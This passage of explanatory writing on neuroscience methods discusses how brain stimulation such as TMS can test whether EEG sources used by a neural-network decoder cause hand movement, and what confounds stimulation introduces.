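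For a source in the brain, the researcher needs stimulation, such as transcranial magnetic stimulation, which uses a magnetic pulse to activate neurons beneath a coil on the scalp. If the researcher decides at random when to stimulate, no hidden common cause can explain a difference between trials with and without stimulation. This removes an ambiguity left by the rules of Weichwald and colleagues, which can't show in response-based experiments whether an associated feature causes the movement or only shares a cause with it.

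An experiment that changes brain activity should measure the movement as well as the network's score. If stimulating a source under C4 raises the right-hand score but doesn't affect the movement, the network responds to that source, but there is no evidence that the source helps to control the hand. A source can also affect the movement without changing the score, if its contributions to the different electrodes cancel in the score. Testing the 2017 paper's causal claim about cortical gamma activity would require changing that activity in the cortex and measuring how the score changes.

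Haufe and colleagues (2013) note that the variables swap roles when an experimenter controls brain activity directly, as in optogenetics, which uses light to control genetically modified neurons. Behaviour is then the measurement, and the forward model predicts it from the activity the experimenter set.

Stimulation has side effects that can be mistaken for a result. A magnetic pulse clicks, can twitch scalp muscles and produces a large artefact in the EEG, and its effects spread to connected brain areas. Stimulating a second site that causes similar sensations helps separate these side effects from the effects of stimulating the intended target. Even with this control, the imposed change may be much stronger than any natural change. If a pulse disrupts a hand movement, that shows the stimulated area can affect the movement, but the small changes in alpha from trial to trial may still have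 no effect on it.
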